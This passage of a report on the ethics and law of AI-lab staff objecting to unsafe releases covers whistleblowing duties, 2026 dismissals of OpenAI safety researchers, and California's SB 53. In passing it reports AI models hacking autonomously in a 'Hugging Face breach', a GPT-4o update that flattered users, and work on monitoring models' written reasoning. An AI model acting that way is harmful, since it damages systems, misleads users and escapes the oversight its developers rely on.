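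Thompson thought that even after such careful accounting, the damage can exceed what the individuals deserve blame for. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees doubt that such gaps in responsibility are as common as people suppose. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), they argued that philosophers had been too quick to conclude that joint action creates them.

Thompson's remedy was to make particular people responsible for the organisation's design. If a laboratory's procedure lets one manager cut a test plan by six-sevenths without anyone else agreeing, somebody wrote that procedure and somebody could change it. This matters for the evaluator's duty because, besides objecting to one launch, she can make a more useful complaint about the procedure itself. Once she tells whoever owns the procedure that it will produce the same situation again, that person can no longer plead ignorance.

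### Does the duty ask for heroism?

In the early 1980s the philosopher Kenneth Alpern argued that engineers must be willing to make sacrifices. He started from an ordinary duty to take care not to contribute to serious harm. Taking care means finding out what harm one's work might do, taking precautions against it, and being ready to give something up to make it less likely. In his view, engineers cannot escape this duty by saying that managers make the decisions, because a dangerous product reaches the public only after engineers design it and submit the design. He reasoned that the harm could not happen if engineers refused to submit designs they had good reason to think dangerous.

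That is true of engineers as a group, but not of the evaluator alone, because her manager can get someone else to sign within an hour. A weaker version of Alpern's conclusion still holds. Contributing to a danger gives the evaluator a reason to make some sacrifice, and that reason gets stronger as the harm and her part in it grow.

One objection is that a duty to resist would make heroism compulsory. People admire firefighters who enter burning buildings, but they also train, equip and insure them, and do not expect a passer-by to do the same. Some evaluators also risk much more than others by objecting. A well-known researcher with savings may have a new job within a week, while a junior colleague could lose a work visa and have to leave the country. If the duty to speak depends on how much a person would lose by speaking, as the duty to help does in ordinary rescues, two people with the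 same test results may have different duties.

Another objection is that the duty falls on the wrong party. A three-week delay would cost the laboratory some revenue, but it could spread that loss over many shareholders. The evaluator would bear the loss of her job alone, even though resisting might not delay the launch. If the public relies on her to stop unsafe launches, companies can keep setting six-day deadlines, legislators can keep leaving them unregulated, and both can blame engineers for not speaking up when a launch goes wrong.

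Alpern also held society responsible. He thought it could support engineers through effective regulation, legal remedies and professional organisations prepared to censure or boycott an employer, or to strike. That support is weak today, which is a good reason to expect less of the evaluator, but it does not excuse writing a falsehood. Refusing to write one takes some courage, though no more than people ordinarily expect of accountants and witnesses.

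The duty also has little to do with being an engineer. *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991), a review of the dispute over De George's article, argues that engineers in large organisations have the same responsibilities as any other employee in a similar position. This view suits AI laboratories, where the person who notices odd results may be a physicist, a contractor or a linguist. Their duty depends on what they know and what their work contributes.

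### Loyalty to the company and to colleagues

Employees often feel that going outside the company is a betrayal. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility* distinguishes two wrongs a whistleblower may commit even when disclosure is right overall. One is breaking a promise, such as a confidentiality agreement. The other is disloyalty, since disclosure can put colleagues out of work and make everyone in the organisation less trusting.

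The business ethicist Ronald Duska denied that employees owe their company any loyalty. In his view, loyalty belongs only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward, such as those within a family. Employment is an exchange of work for pay, so a company is not a proper object of loyalty, and the evaluator does not betray it by resisting.

Corvino (2002), in *Loyalty in business?*, replied that Duska's argument fails whether its phrase about self-sacrifice is read narrowly or broadly. If the meaning is narrow, loyalty is also appropriate in relationships that don't fit it. Professional footballers, for example, can be loyal to teammates although everyone is there partly for the money. If the meaning is broad, employment qualifies, because people do stay late to rescue a colleague's project without expecting anything in return. The failure of Duska's argument doesn't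 prove that employees owe loyalty, so anyone who thinks they do still has to explain why.

The evaluator does not have to wait for that debate to end. Corvino rejected Duska's view of companies but agreed with him that loyalty does not conflict with the duty to blow the whistle. Robert Larmer similarly argued in 1992 that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer. Someone who takes the car keys from a drunk friend is being a good friend, even if the friend is furious. The comparison is weaker when disclosure does the company lasting damage, because taking the keys inconveniences the friend for only an evening.

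Loyalty should therefore guide how she objects more than whether she does. It gives her a reason to warn the laboratory before anyone else, to disclose no more than the danger requires, and to avoid blaming colleagues who had no say. A promise of confidentiality is a separate reason for restraint, but it has limits. Few people would think that an agreement to protect trade secrets obliges her to help mislead the public about a risk to its water supply.

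### Staying or leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to someone they are afraid of losing, but a person who has left can no longer use that threat.

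Resignation also removes the people who care most. Suppose six members of a ten-person evaluation team would insist on finishing the tests. Three of them resign in protest, and managers replace them with people who are comfortable with six-day schedules. Now only three of the ten would insist. The resignations have made the next premature release more likely, unless the publicity or the trouble of replacing three experts changes the managers' minds.

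Hirschman also saw that people who leave an organisation that harms the general public can still suffer from that harm, unlike customers who stop buying a bad product. If the evaluator resigned tonight, she would still drink water from a plant that the model might help someone to attack. She would have no part in the next false report, but the danger would remain, and the laboratory could still use the tests she has already run.

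These are good arguments for staying, but they are also convenient for someone with a high salary. Hirschman noticed that as an organisation deteriorates, people can become more convinced that they must stay to prevent something worse. The evaluator could then treat almost anything the laboratory does as a reason not to leave. To guard against this, she could write down in advance what would make her go, such as a second false statement or the loss of her right to see results. She should also be able to name something her presence has changed, such as a test that managers restored or a launch that they postponed. If she can name nothing after two years, the argument that a less cautious person would replace her becomes weak, because the replacement could hardly have achieved less.

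### From the firmest duty to the most disputed

The arguments support some of the evaluator's possible duties much better than others. In rough order, starting with the best supported:

1. Not to certify falsely. De George's concern with harm and Davis's concern with complicity both count against signing, and the duty holds even if the model proves harmless. It requires no estimate of risk, only that she not assert what she knows to be untrue. She may still sign an accurate report that managers then use to justify a launch.
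2. To object. Telling her manager about the two results costs her little and gives the company a chance to correct itself. An objection can be wrong without doing much damage, so an ambiguous sign is enough to require one.
3. To escalate. If the manager ignores her, people with more authority need the same information. The dispute is about how far she must go. Writing to the safety committee is a modest request, while pursuing board members one by one after several refusals is much more to ask, particularly of a junior employee.
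4. To refuse further work on the release. She might decline to write the launch material, for example, or to adapt the model for customers. Alpern's argument supports refusal when the danger is serious and her contribution is close to it. Replaceability weakens the duty more here than in the case of the signature, because the work itself may be honest and someone else may do it less carefully.
5. To disclose outside the company. When the risk is grave but improbable, De George's conditions make disclosure permissible at most on a strict reading, whereas complicity in a public falsehood can make it obligatory. The case for a duty is strongest if the laboratory is concealing the results, the recipient can act on them, and she has time to try nothing else. A confidential report to a regulator is easier to require of her than an interview with a newspaper, since it does less harm if she turns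 out to be mistaken.
6. To resign. She is nearly always free to leave, but seldom has a duty to. The case for one is strongest when her job consists mainly of producing assurances that she knows to be false and she has no remaining chance of changing them. If she can still get two odd results in front of someone who will read them, she may do more good by staying.

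## What happens to engineers who object?

How much an engineer should risk depends partly on what they are likely to lose by objecting and whether the objection is likely to work. Nobody has counted how often AI laboratories punish staff who object to a release, or how often they listen. The evidence consists of a study of whistleblowers in other industries, a few surveys, and several recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which remain in dispute.

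### How often whistleblowers suffer for it

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases come from 15 industries and run from 1978 to 2020, before ChatGPT's release. Beri and Baker typically spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work. Where these sources did not settle a point, they gave a range, with the lower figure counting only the clear cases and the higher one adding all the unclear ones.

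| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third seem to have held a grudge. People tend to describe their own motives generously, so Beri and Baker compared each account with other people's and considered what colleagues who stayed silent stood to lose. A warning from someone with a grudge may still be right, since an engineer may well resent managers who have ignored a real danger for a year.

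Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. Continuing wrongdoing lasted a median of three years in the 19 cases with a known end date, while an engineer who objects to an AI release may have only days.

These percentages are a poor guide to the risk an ordinary engineer runs. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample of all whistleblowers, the true rate of retaliation could be from about 40% to 80%. The lists also favour famous cases, and a dismissal helps to make a case famous. Suppose 1,000 people report a danger and their employers punish 100 of them. If half of those 100 become well known, but only 3% of the other 900 do, about 65% of the well-known cases will involve punishment, although the true rate is 10%. The sample could also understate the risk, because Beri and Baker included only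 successful reports, and people whose employers silenced them before anyone listened may have fared worse.

Only four of the 30 tried to stay anonymous, and two of those later lost their anonymity. The choice of famous cases probably affects this number too. Anonymity may protect an evaluator at an AI laboratory less than it protects most whistleblowers, because only a handful of colleagues may have seen the test result. Beri and Baker also expect whistleblowers in AI to lose a lot, because their careers are lucrative and the people at the leading laboratories form a small social circle.

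### What engineers expect

Many engineers never get as far as whistleblowing. For *It's About Power* (2023), David Gray Widder, Derrick Zhen and colleagues collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether an entire industry should exist. Engineers who tried to resolve them were often hindered by their employer's incentives or their own insecure position, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need the collective power to resolve ethical problems as well as help recognising them. That may be why reminding developers of ACM's code made no observed difference to their answers in the earlier experiment. The participants in Widder's study described their own experiences, so the results are better evidence of which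 obstacles exist than of how common they are.

Engineers may also stay silent because they expect nobody to act. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite a survey of laboratory employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit Koch founded to support insiders who want to raise concerns. Respondents rated how confident they were that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, and all of them chose "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident". Ganz and Koch blame this on a lack of AI expertise in government.

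They do not give the number of respondents, which matters for a unanimous result. If 20 randomly chosen employees all answered this way, the true share among all employees could be as low as 86%. With five respondents, it could be as low as 55%. Employees who answer a survey from a whistleblowing charity may also be more worried than their colleagues. The question was about the government, so the answers do not show whether employees trust their own managers or expect punishment.

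### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whose work was to find out whether its models were safe. The dispute was about contact with outsiders and the handling of information, not about a particular launch.

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described that work in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak studied how well people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. He had helped trace why the Astra models were harder to monitor this way, and he was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and worked on the same investigation. He was also trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang helped lead OpenAI's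 work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarizes The Wall Street Journal's reporting on the events leading to the dismissals. In September, The Information published an article about a design used in Astra that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

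Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI suspected three people of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, METR's partner in the Hugging Face investigation. The company found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with him.

OpenAI said publicly that the three fired safety team members had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not specify them. Each of the three has described a different explanation from the company.

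Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that the only reason the company gave him, orally and without details, was the way he had communicated with METR.

According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied this and called the stated reasons a pretext. In the letter, he and his colleagues said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, kept his managers informed, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.

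Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for reading an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and IT failed to remove that access when she asked. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She said she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

All three deny being the source of The Information's article. They say the article harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to designs that people cannot monitor.

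### Fear among colleagues

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outsiders in ways that had been normal a month earlier. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent assessors work inside the company, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

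The public has only their word for how their former colleagues felt, but unexplained dismissals can easily have this effect. Suppose an evaluator would lose $2 million in future pay and shares if OpenAI dismissed her. If she thinks asking an outside expert for advice carries a 0.1% chance of dismissal, the expected cost of asking is $2,000. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 5%, the expected cost is $100,000. She may stop asking for advice even though nobody has told her to, and even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals. A clear rule would reassure her if she could follow it and still do her job.

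OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside assessors. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo the company gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

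The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, but in November the company named METR among the four organisations that would carry out assessments on its premises.

### What remains unproven

OpenAI has not said which rules the three broke or published evidence of what they shared. The disappearing messages may have contained secrets, or the three may have used them for privacy, as many people do. If the messages are gone, it may be impossible to find out.

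OpenAI's statements are also hard to reconcile. It did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini, but Korbak says METR was the only reason it gave him. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests this work was at least part of its complaint. However, an employer can object to how someone shared information without objecting to the safety concern behind it.

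OpenAI had good reason to worry about leaks. A rival could copy the design of a new model, and a few weeks earlier the authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. To decide whether safety advocacy also played a part in the dismissals, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. The company's explanation would look weak if dozens of employees had used disappearing messages with outsiders and it dismissed only the three who had campaigned for more openness, but much stronger if it had dismissed engineers with no interest in safety for similar conduct.

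A partial precedent is the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Zvi's 2024 commentary *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's account that the company told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of a memo about its weak security that he had sent to the board after a major security incident. He said that human resources had already given him an official warning for sending the memo.

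The two episodes could mean that OpenAI has used its confidentiality rules against critics. They could also mean that safety researchers consult outsiders more than other staff do, and so break strict rules more often. A rule that many people break is also dangerous because it lets the employer choose whom to punish.

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the US House wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

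The members' letter also cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. In its own account of the breach, OpenAI did not give schedule pressure as a reason for the missing monitor. If the report is right, employees raised the problem and executives overruled them to protect a launch schedule. The members complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out when it answered an earlier letter on 31 August.

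### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months as a researcher, giving up his stake in the company. On 8 September he wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to NPR, the Hugging Face breach contributed to his decision, although it happened at a rival company.

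Coxon warned about the industry as a whole. He did not identify a model that Anthropic was about to release too early or a test that the company had skipped, so Anthropic could not have answered him by delaying one product. This also let him speak without revealing confidential results. Several current Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him, so in this case engineers could give the same warning without resigning, though a resignation may have attracted more attention.

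Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action within days. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill that would require developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person could activate. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. They introduced it that month, but it has not become law.

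Attention was easier to get than legislation. House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election. Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority, but Coxon did not persuade every Democrat. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

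New York City's council discussed the warning at a hearing on 5 October. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, and Coxon confirmed that he would. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned that it could subpoena them. Meta had already agreed to attend. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not replied.

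The council was considering several bills. One would directly address premature release by requiring outside validation of some AI systems before anyone could deploy them in the city. Another, sponsored by Menin, would pay whistleblowers who reported violations by AI companies a share of the penalties recovered. A third would let people harmed by AI systems sue the developers in some circumstances. None of these was law when the hearing opened, but the companies had agreed to let their representatives face questions in public alongside former employees.

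Coxon's resignation also came shortly before a change at OpenAI. On 12 September, four days after his post, Altman said that the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The resignation may not have prompted the change, because OpenAI already had other reasons to act. In July, the breach had become public and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had called for slower development. METR had then published its findings in late August.

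Other resignations attracted less attention from legislators, although the people who resigned knew more directly about releases. OpenAI answered David Robinson's essay with a list of improvements it was already making. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who jointly led a team on controlling highly capable AI, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company then announced a new Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have improved oversight, but OpenAI had chosen the remedy itself, and VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* notes that many of the members came from OpenAI's existing board. The article also notes that OpenAI announced at the same time that it had begun training its next frontier model.

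### Exit agreements and equity

A resignation can inform the public only if the person who resigns is free to speak. A non-disclosure agreement bars someone from revealing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticizing the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets.

In 2024 OpenAI employees complained that the company had asked staff to sign non-disparagement agreements tied to their shares. People who later criticised OpenAI could lose the chance to profit from those shares, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company that year, refused the terms.

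An arrangement like this puts strong pressure on departing employees to sign, even if they all think the public should hear their concerns. Suppose 20 employees leave, each with $1 million in shares they have already earned. If 19 of them sign, the company has secured the silence of 19 well-informed people without paying them anything extra. The twentieth gives up $1 million for the right to criticise. But the arrangement is fragile, because one person who refuses can tell everyone else about it.

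Vox obtained the agreements and published them in May 2024. After protests, OpenAI said it would release past employees from the non-disparagement terms. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, credited the company for this but warned that people might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" if they disclosed something.

In June 2024 Hilton and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, and asked for protection from retaliation, as reported in South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed. It also pointed to its safety committee and an anonymous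 "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline can help someone with a complaint about their manager, but it is less useful for complaints about the company's leaders unless the reports go to a person who can overrule them.

In July 2024, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley then also wrote to the company, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Other senators had noticed that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and they asked in the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* whether the company followed the same practices.

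These questions put OpenAI's treatment of its staff on the public record two years before it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. But the change in exit terms could not have helped them much. It let former employees criticise the company without losing their shares, whereas these three lost their jobs over how OpenAI said they had handled information while they worked there.

### Which objections changed anything?

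The known objections at AI laboratories have had very different results:

| Objection | What followed | Known cost to the people who objected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers raise concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during testing (2026) | OpenAI shelves the release | None |
| Some OpenAI testers find the GPT-4o update slightly off (2025) | OpenAI releases it, withdraws it within days and changes its launch rules | None |
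| Two OpenAI employees reportedly warn about poor monitoring (2026) | No known change before the Hugging Face breach | None |
| Kokotajlo refuses OpenAI's exit terms (2024) | OpenAI releases past employees from non-disparagement terms after protests | Shares put at risk |
| Coxon resigns from Anthropic (2026) | Proposals in Congress and testimony invited in New York | Job and equity |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang press for openness at OpenAI (2026) | OpenAI restates its commitments; members of Congress demand answers | Jobs |

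Only the objection to GPT-6.1 Astra is known to have stopped a release. The researchers had test results showing specific faults and raised them before the launch, and finding such faults was part of their job. The testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update had only an impression to report, and OpenAI had not yet promised to block launches over such faults.

The known cases probably understate how often internal objections succeed, because an evaluator who gets more testing time has less reason to talk to a reporter than one who resigns after being refused. They also leave out engineers who gave up after a first conversation, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

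Public objections have been more effective at changing company policy than at changing release decisions. OpenAI could drop its non-disparagement terms without delaying a product, and the terms were hard to defend once people could read them. Release decisions are more expensive to change, and they depend on confidential evidence that an engineer may not be free to publish. Public objections also often come too late. Uber's executives, too, stopped the road tests only after the fatal crash, although Robbie Miller had warned them five days earlier.

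No law is known to have resulted from any of these objections alone. Coxon helped put AI on the agenda in Congress, but the members who responded had different ideas about what to do, and some had already been working on their proposals. A resignation can give legislators a reason to act sooner, but they still need a majority to pass a law.

Dismissal or resignation does not always end a career. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group, and was expected to testify in New York. Few junior engineers could count on such influence, and Beri and Baker's figures suggest that harm to a career is more common than benefit.

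Employees can reduce the risk to each person by objecting together. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed the open letter calling for slower AI development. OpenAI could dismiss three employees and carry on, but dismissing all 394 would have disrupted its work. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman backed him. The letter may have influenced both men, though neither the timing nor their public support proves it. Collective objection is less suited to stopping a particular launch. A public letter cannot include confidential test results, and the model may already be on sale by the time an evaluator finds enough colleagues who know about a fault and are willing to sign.

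## What legal protection does an engineer who objects have?

An American employer can usually dismiss an engineer for objecting to a release, unless a statute or a contract forbids it. Employment in nearly every US state is "at-will" by default, which means either side can end it at any time, for any reason or none. Legislatures and courts have made exceptions, and a dismissed engineer who wants compensation has to show that the dismissal falls under one of them.

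Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. They help a bookkeeper who discovers fraud much more than an AI evaluator, because a company that releases a poorly tested model has often broken no law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's general whistleblower law (section 1102.5 of its Labor Code) protects employees who tell a government agency or a superior about something they reasonably believe to be illegal, but not employees who report a serious danger that breaks no rule. Under that law alone, OpenAI could have dismissed the testers who reported that the GPT-4o update seemed slightly off, unless they could identify a law that the model's flattery of users violated.

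### Can a professional code protect an engineer in court?

Professional codes could fill this gap if courts held employers to them. Engineers tried to get courts to do so after the Bay Area Rapid Transit district (BART), which was building San Francisco's new rail system, dismissed Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder and Holger Hjortsvang in March 1972. The three had doubts about the automatic train control system and took them to a member of BART's board when their managers did not act. That October, soon after the first line opened, a train failed to stop at Fremont station and ran off the end of the track, injuring several people.

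The engineers sued. IEEE, which was not a party to the case, supported them with a friend-of-the-court brief. It asked the court to recognise an unwritten term in every engineer's employment contract that would bar the employer from dismissing the engineer for protecting the public as the profession requires. BART and the engineers settled in 1975, before the trial, so no court ruled on the argument. Such a term would have helped engineers whose employers had broken no law. But employers could have written contracts that excluded it, and it is unclear whether the argument would cover a physicist or linguist who evaluates AI models and belongs to no engineering body.

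In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on a similar question in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical*. Grace Pierce, a physician, was working on a liquid medicine that contained saccharin, which some researchers then suspected of causing cancer. She thought it wrong to test the medicine on people while saccharin's safety was in dispute, and refused to continue. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued. The court held that even an at-will employee can sue over a dismissal that violates a clear mandate of public policy, and that a professional code can sometimes express such a mandate. Pierce still lost, because the court found that the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the work. It also noted that the company needed the federal drug regulator's approval before it could test the medicine on anyone.

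An AI engineer could use the second of those reasons in their own favour. A laboratory seldom needs anyone's approval to release a model, so if it ignores the engineer's warning, there is usually no regulator to stop the release. The court's demand for a clear mandate is harder to meet. ACM's call for "extraordinary care" with machine learning leaves a great deal to judgement. The software engineers' rule against approving software without good reason to think it safe is more definite, but a judge could still see it as the private rule of a voluntary body. The decision also binds only New Jersey's courts, and the largest American laboratories are in California.

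### Promises that became legal duties

California strengthened legal protection for AI workers in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act turns some of a laboratory's safety promises into legal duties, and it protects certain employees who report a grave danger, even if nobody has broken the law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks and reviews those assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. The company must also publish a summary of the assessments and their results by the day of release. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it has followed its framework, although honest and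 reasonable mistakes are exempt. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

A laboratory that skips a test it promised in its framework breaks California law. The general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports this to a government agency or a superior, including employees whose work has nothing to do with safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that employees can, for the first time, correct a company's public statements about its framework, though only by telling the authorities.

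How much this protects an engineer depends on how the company writes its framework. Stopping at 40 trials violates a framework that promises 280, but may not violate one that promises "appropriate testing". A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. As the statute is worded, the company could drop a test, release the model and tell the public about the change a few weeks later.

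### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

When a danger involves no violation of the law, SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injury from a loss of control over a model, and injury or damage from the theft of a model's weights. If a covered employee's report meets the law's conditions, the company may not punish the employee for making it or use a policy or contract, including a confidentiality agreement, to prevent it.

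California's statute protects an employee's report only if it goes to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out the state's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send their own reports of critical safety incidents there. It may also leave out members of Congress, because the statute does not define "federal authority". Outside evaluators are not on the list either, so the statute would not have protected an employee for contacting METR, which was at issue in one of the 2026 dismissals at OpenAI.

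The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. "Reasonable cause" means that a mistaken employee keeps the protection if the evidence justified the belief. A catastrophic risk has to meet all of these requirements:

- It is a foreseeable and material risk that one of the company's models will materially contribute to the harm.
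- The harm would be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. A fall in share prices does not count.
- All of that harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

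The threshold depends on how bad the incident would be, and the statute specifies no minimum probability. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths could qualify, but a near-certainty of 40 deaths could not unless at least 11 more people would be seriously injured. The words "material" and "substantial" presumably exclude very remote dangers, but an engineer deciding whether to report cannot know where a judge would draw the line. The Institute for Law & AI expects this uncertainty to discourage reporting. It also points out that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

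The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up across many users. Plaintiffs suing over GPT-4o allege that conversations with ChatGPT contributed to several suicides. Even if there were more than 50 such deaths, each would be a separate incident, and none would clearly fit the listed kinds of conduct.

The list also excludes some dangers that are large and sudden. The evaluator in the discussion of moral duty who had six days was testing whether a model could help an untrained person break into a water plant. If a person directs the attack, the model is not acting without human oversight, so the danger is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53 even if 1,000 people could die. If she had been testing whether the model would attack the plant on its own, the danger could have qualified, though the harm to the public would be much the same.

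The Hugging Face breach involved models acting on their own, and Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover that either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The breach did not kill or injure anyone, and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. An employee who had warned about the missing monitor beforehand would have had to argue that the same weakness could lead to far greater harm.

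### The anonymous channel

Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee can use it if they believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The company must tell the employee every month how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report concerned.

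This deals with one cause of failed escalation, which is that a manager with a launch to protect doesn't pass a warning on. A quarterly report might also have brought the May warning about OpenAI's agents to directors, though possibly not in time to prevent the Hugging Face breach. A tester who finds a fault six days before a launch would get the first monthly update more than three weeks after the launch.

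An employee who reports anonymously may still be identified, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company to look for the person who made a report. An employee needs only good faith to use the reporting channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but vague concern about a model and is then identified may therefore have no claim under SB 53, even if they used the channel properly.

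### What a dismissed employee can win

Suppose a covered employee reports a catastrophic danger on Monday and the company dismisses her on Friday, citing poor performance. She must show in court that her report was probably a contributing factor, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove, by the much stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A company with months of documented complaints about her work might be able to prove this. It would be much harder if she had received a favourable review five weeks earlier, as Robert Gruendel says he did at Figure AI.

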